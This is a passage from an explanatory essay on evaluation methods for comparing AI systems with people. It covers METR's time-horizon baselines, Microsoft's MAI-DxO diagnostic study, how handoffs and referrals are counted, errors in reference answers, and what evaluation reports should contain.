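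Estimating task length from successful human attempts alone mostly makes the AI look worse by shortening its time horizon. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, after one hour and two hours, and the others give up after three. The geometric mean of the successful times is 1.4 hours. If the other two would have finished after six and eight hours, the length should be 3.1 hours. An AI that completes half of such tasks would be assigned a time horizon less than half as long as it should be.

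Researchers could at least count the time spent on an unfinished attempt, which in this example would give a minimum length of 2.1 hours.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded. They dropped failed attempts partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or interruptions. METR also paid bonuses for success and speed, so someone who was stuck could earn more by giving up and starting another task. These are fair reasons to distrust the failures, but paying people more for sustained effort would have made them more informative.

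The treatment of failures can even change whether people or AI come out ahead. METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated these people's time horizon as they do for AI, counting failures, it came to about 90 minutes, compared with 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. That is far below the roughly eight hours one might expect from the time limit. The researchers think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low, which seems right, but these data don't show by how much.

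The choice of people matters at least as much. On a few real problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI's success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times, so METR's time horizons probably describe work by skilled people who are new to a project.

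Some tasks have no usable human times, so researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks (12%) in the 2025 analysis. In the newer set of 228 tasks, 29% have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

These faults matter less for comparing AIs with each other, since every AI faces the same task lengths. But a baseline that keeps only successes has no human failure rate, so it can't be used to tell whether an AI fails less often than people.

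### What Microsoft's doctors could use

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays five doctors who debate a case. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives these scores:

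| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases, physicians without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| Very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

If the two groups of physicians were otherwise alike, reference materials explain 14 points of the 61-point gap between the AI and the unaided physicians, and something else explains the other 47.

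An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), compared the AI only with unaided doctors. The researchers banned search engines because the cases, from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, were available online. The ban was a sensible way to prevent cheating, but it also took away tools that doctors use every day.

The physicians and the AI followed the same procedure. Each case began with a few sentences about the patient. The physician or AI then asked questions and ordered tests, and a second language model with access to the case file provided only what they requested. If a test wasn't in the file, the model generated a plausible result. Physicians who checked 508 of its responses found problems in eight, and none gave away the diagnosis.

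However, the AI's main score covered 304 cases, while the 21 physicians worked only on the 56 newest. This difference probably didn't help the AI, because it tended to do slightly better on those 56. Chance can't explain the gap either, because an AI score of about 80% on 56 cases is uncertain by roughly 10 points each way, while the physicians averaged 20% and the best of them reached 41%.

The comparison only partly matched the AI and physicians on time and money. Physicians had no time limit and spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. The AI's highest score, 85.5%, came from combining several simulated panels, which is more like consulting several groups of doctors than one. But the AI's advantage didn't depend on a larger testing budget, since a cheaper version was right on 79.9% of cases and ordered about $2,400 of tests and visits per case, compared with almost $3,000 for physicians.

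OpenAI's o3 marked the answers, and MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so o3 might have favored answers written by a copy of itself. It probably didn't, because Microsoft's physicians independently marked 112 of the answers and disagreed with o3 on only five. They thought o3 had been too strict on four of those.

#### The mix of patients

The AI did far better than the physicians on both of Microsoft's sets of cases, so it would stay ahead under any weighting of the two. The AI did slightly worse on the emergency cases than on the "very hard" ones, while physicians did better on the emergency cases, so how hard the cases were for people was a poor guide to how hard they were for the AI.

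Neither set of cases represents everything a doctor sees. Nori and colleagues note that none of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure false alarms. A general practice with many such patients would need a different comparison.

Human scores also vary greatly between sets of emergency cases. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, physicians were right in 92% of cases and three versions of ChatGPT in 97% to 99%. Physicians scored from 47% to 92%, depending on the cases and the marking, so it would be wrong to compare an AI's score from one of these studies with a human score from another.

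Giving both sides the same information can also put people at a disadvantage. The AI in the study that Semafor describes worked from text alone, whereas doctors normally use images, sounds and nonverbal cues as well, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Such a test shows who reasons better from a written record. Researchers who want to predict results in a clinic also need to test doctors working in their usual way.

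Microsoft's test was a simulation and did not show how the system would affect patient outcomes (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The company has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### People refer cases too

Both the AI and the physicians in Microsoft's test had to commit to a diagnosis in every case. For the AI, this measures forced error, so handoffs can't improve its score. But the physicians were 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, who in practice might have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The news site TechCrunch raised this objection, according to 박.

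Nori and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to expect one doctor to master such a range of cases, and ask whether AI should instead be compared with a hospital-like team. Both comparisons are useful. An AI in a remote clinic with nobody to call should be compared with a single generalist, and an AI in a large hospital with a generalist plus the specialists who receive the referrals.

In every setting, researchers have to count human referrals by the same rule as the AI's handoffs. In the worked example, people working alone might refer half of the 200 hard cases to specialists, who err on 5% of those referrals. Staff who receive the AI's handoffs might also refer half of the hard ones.

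| Rule for cases passed on | AI's error rate | People's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 3.75% | 2.6% |
| Count each one as a failure | 23% | 12.3% |
| Make the first decision-maker answer | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Follow each case to its final decision | 4.6% | 2.8% |

People do better than the AI under every scoring rule, as long as the same rule applies to both. But a study that left out the AI's handoffs and counted people's referrals as failures would report error rates of 3.75% for the AI and 12.3% for people, making the AI's error rate appear to be less than a third of people's.

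Leaving cases out is the weakest rule even when researchers apply it to both sides, because the AI and people are then scored on different sets of cases, here 80% of the total for the AI and 90% for people.

### Cost and uncertain answers

The obvious objection to this design is that it requires so much human work. METR's longer human attempts took about four and a half hours each, so 1,200 of them would take about 5,400 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's approach for tying every benchmark to its own human study, and proposes predicting human times from the performance of AI models. That could reduce the human work needed to estimate how long a task is, but it can't replace people in a comparison with AI, because the human figure would then depend on the AI results.

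These comparisons often take less work than expected. At the pace of Microsoft's physicians, 1,200 diagnoses would take about 240 hours. Task agents usually have failure rates much higher than 3.75%, and larger differences take fewer cases to detect. A study needs about 290 tasks per group to distinguish a 30% failure rate from a 20% one. Researchers can also reuse the human results to evaluate later AIs, provided the cases stay out of training data and the tools people use haven't changed much.

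Possible errors in the reference answers are a harder problem. Suppose each case has a yes-or-no answer and the reference is wrong on 2% of cases, at random. The AI's measured error on kept cases would rise from 3.75% to 5.6%, and people's from 1.9% to 3.8%. The gap would barely change, but people would appear to make about two-thirds as many errors as the AI instead of half, and the study would need almost 2,200 cases per group instead of 1,200.

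Mistakes in the reference answers aren't always random. A panel of radiologists may miss the same things as the radiologists in the study, which would make people look better than they are. Where possible, researchers can reduce this problem by waiting to see which patients become ill. Otherwise, they can use several judges, publish how often the judges disagree, and recalculate the results without the disputed cases. If the ranking changes, the study hasn't shown whether the AI or the people are better.

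### The evaluation contract

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that companies and regulators often use routine monitoring data to make comparisons the data can't support. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what must be true before such data count as evidence for a particular claim. The contract covers five ways the data can fail to match the claim.

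The contract's requirements are abstract, so the last column applies them to the claim that Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions as safely as physicians do. The evidence for that claim is the 91% agreement rate from Utah.

| Mismatch | What the contract must specify | Problem with the 91% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct | The ability in question, and why the outcome measures it | Agreement with a physician is not the same as safety |
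| Exposure | The opportunities to fail that form the denominator | It leaves out the 28% of requests that the AI escalated |
| Domain | The users and conditions the claim covers | It covers only renewals of 191 common drugs |
| Capture | How events enter the record and who classifies them | Physicians saw only the information the AI had gathered |
| Governance | Who controls the data and chooses the comparison | The reviewers were Doctronic's own |

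The contract mainly adds to the seven steps a requirement that evaluators state the claim first. The 91% would support the narrower claim that physicians seldom object to the renewals the AI recommends.

The contract also addresses a conflict of interest that a good sampling plan can't remove. The company that runs an AI usually has the most complete logs and the strongest interest in the result. Lin and colleagues still want companies to take part, because outsiders often can't evaluate an AI meaningfully without company data. They recommend open methods, outside audits, controlled access to data and independent replication. They also want developers to decide before deployment what to record, since information not collected at the time may be impossible to recover.

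So far the contract is only a concept. Lin and colleagues developed it from driving data, and they say its use in other fields needs more research. The contract also doesn't specify how closely conditions must match, so two evaluators could complete it honestly and still disagree about whether a comparison is fair.

### What a report should contain

Existing standards cover parts of what readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between the human test and the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports against the standard and found that many of the recommended details appeared only inconsistently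 and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Chatrath and colleagues propose a "deployment profile" for task agents that includes the combined reliability, the amount of human review, the cost and the assumptions behind them. The profile does not include an error rate for people working alone, which a buyer would need to judge whether the agent is an improvement.

| Figure | Details to give with it |
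| --- | --- |
| Cases received | The number excluded in advance, and why |
| Coverage | The handoff rule, and who started the handoffs |
| Error on kept cases | The AI's and people's rates on the same cases |
| Error on handed-off cases | The AI's unused decisions, people deciding from scratch, and people receiving handoffs |
| Forced error | The AI's rate and people's rate over all cases |
| Combined error | The rate for people working without the AI |
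| Error by difficulty | How researchers set the labels before the AI ran |
| Human attempts | Numbers completed, failed, abandoned and referred, with people's specialty, tools and time |
| Uncertainty | A range for each rate, and how often the judges disagreed |
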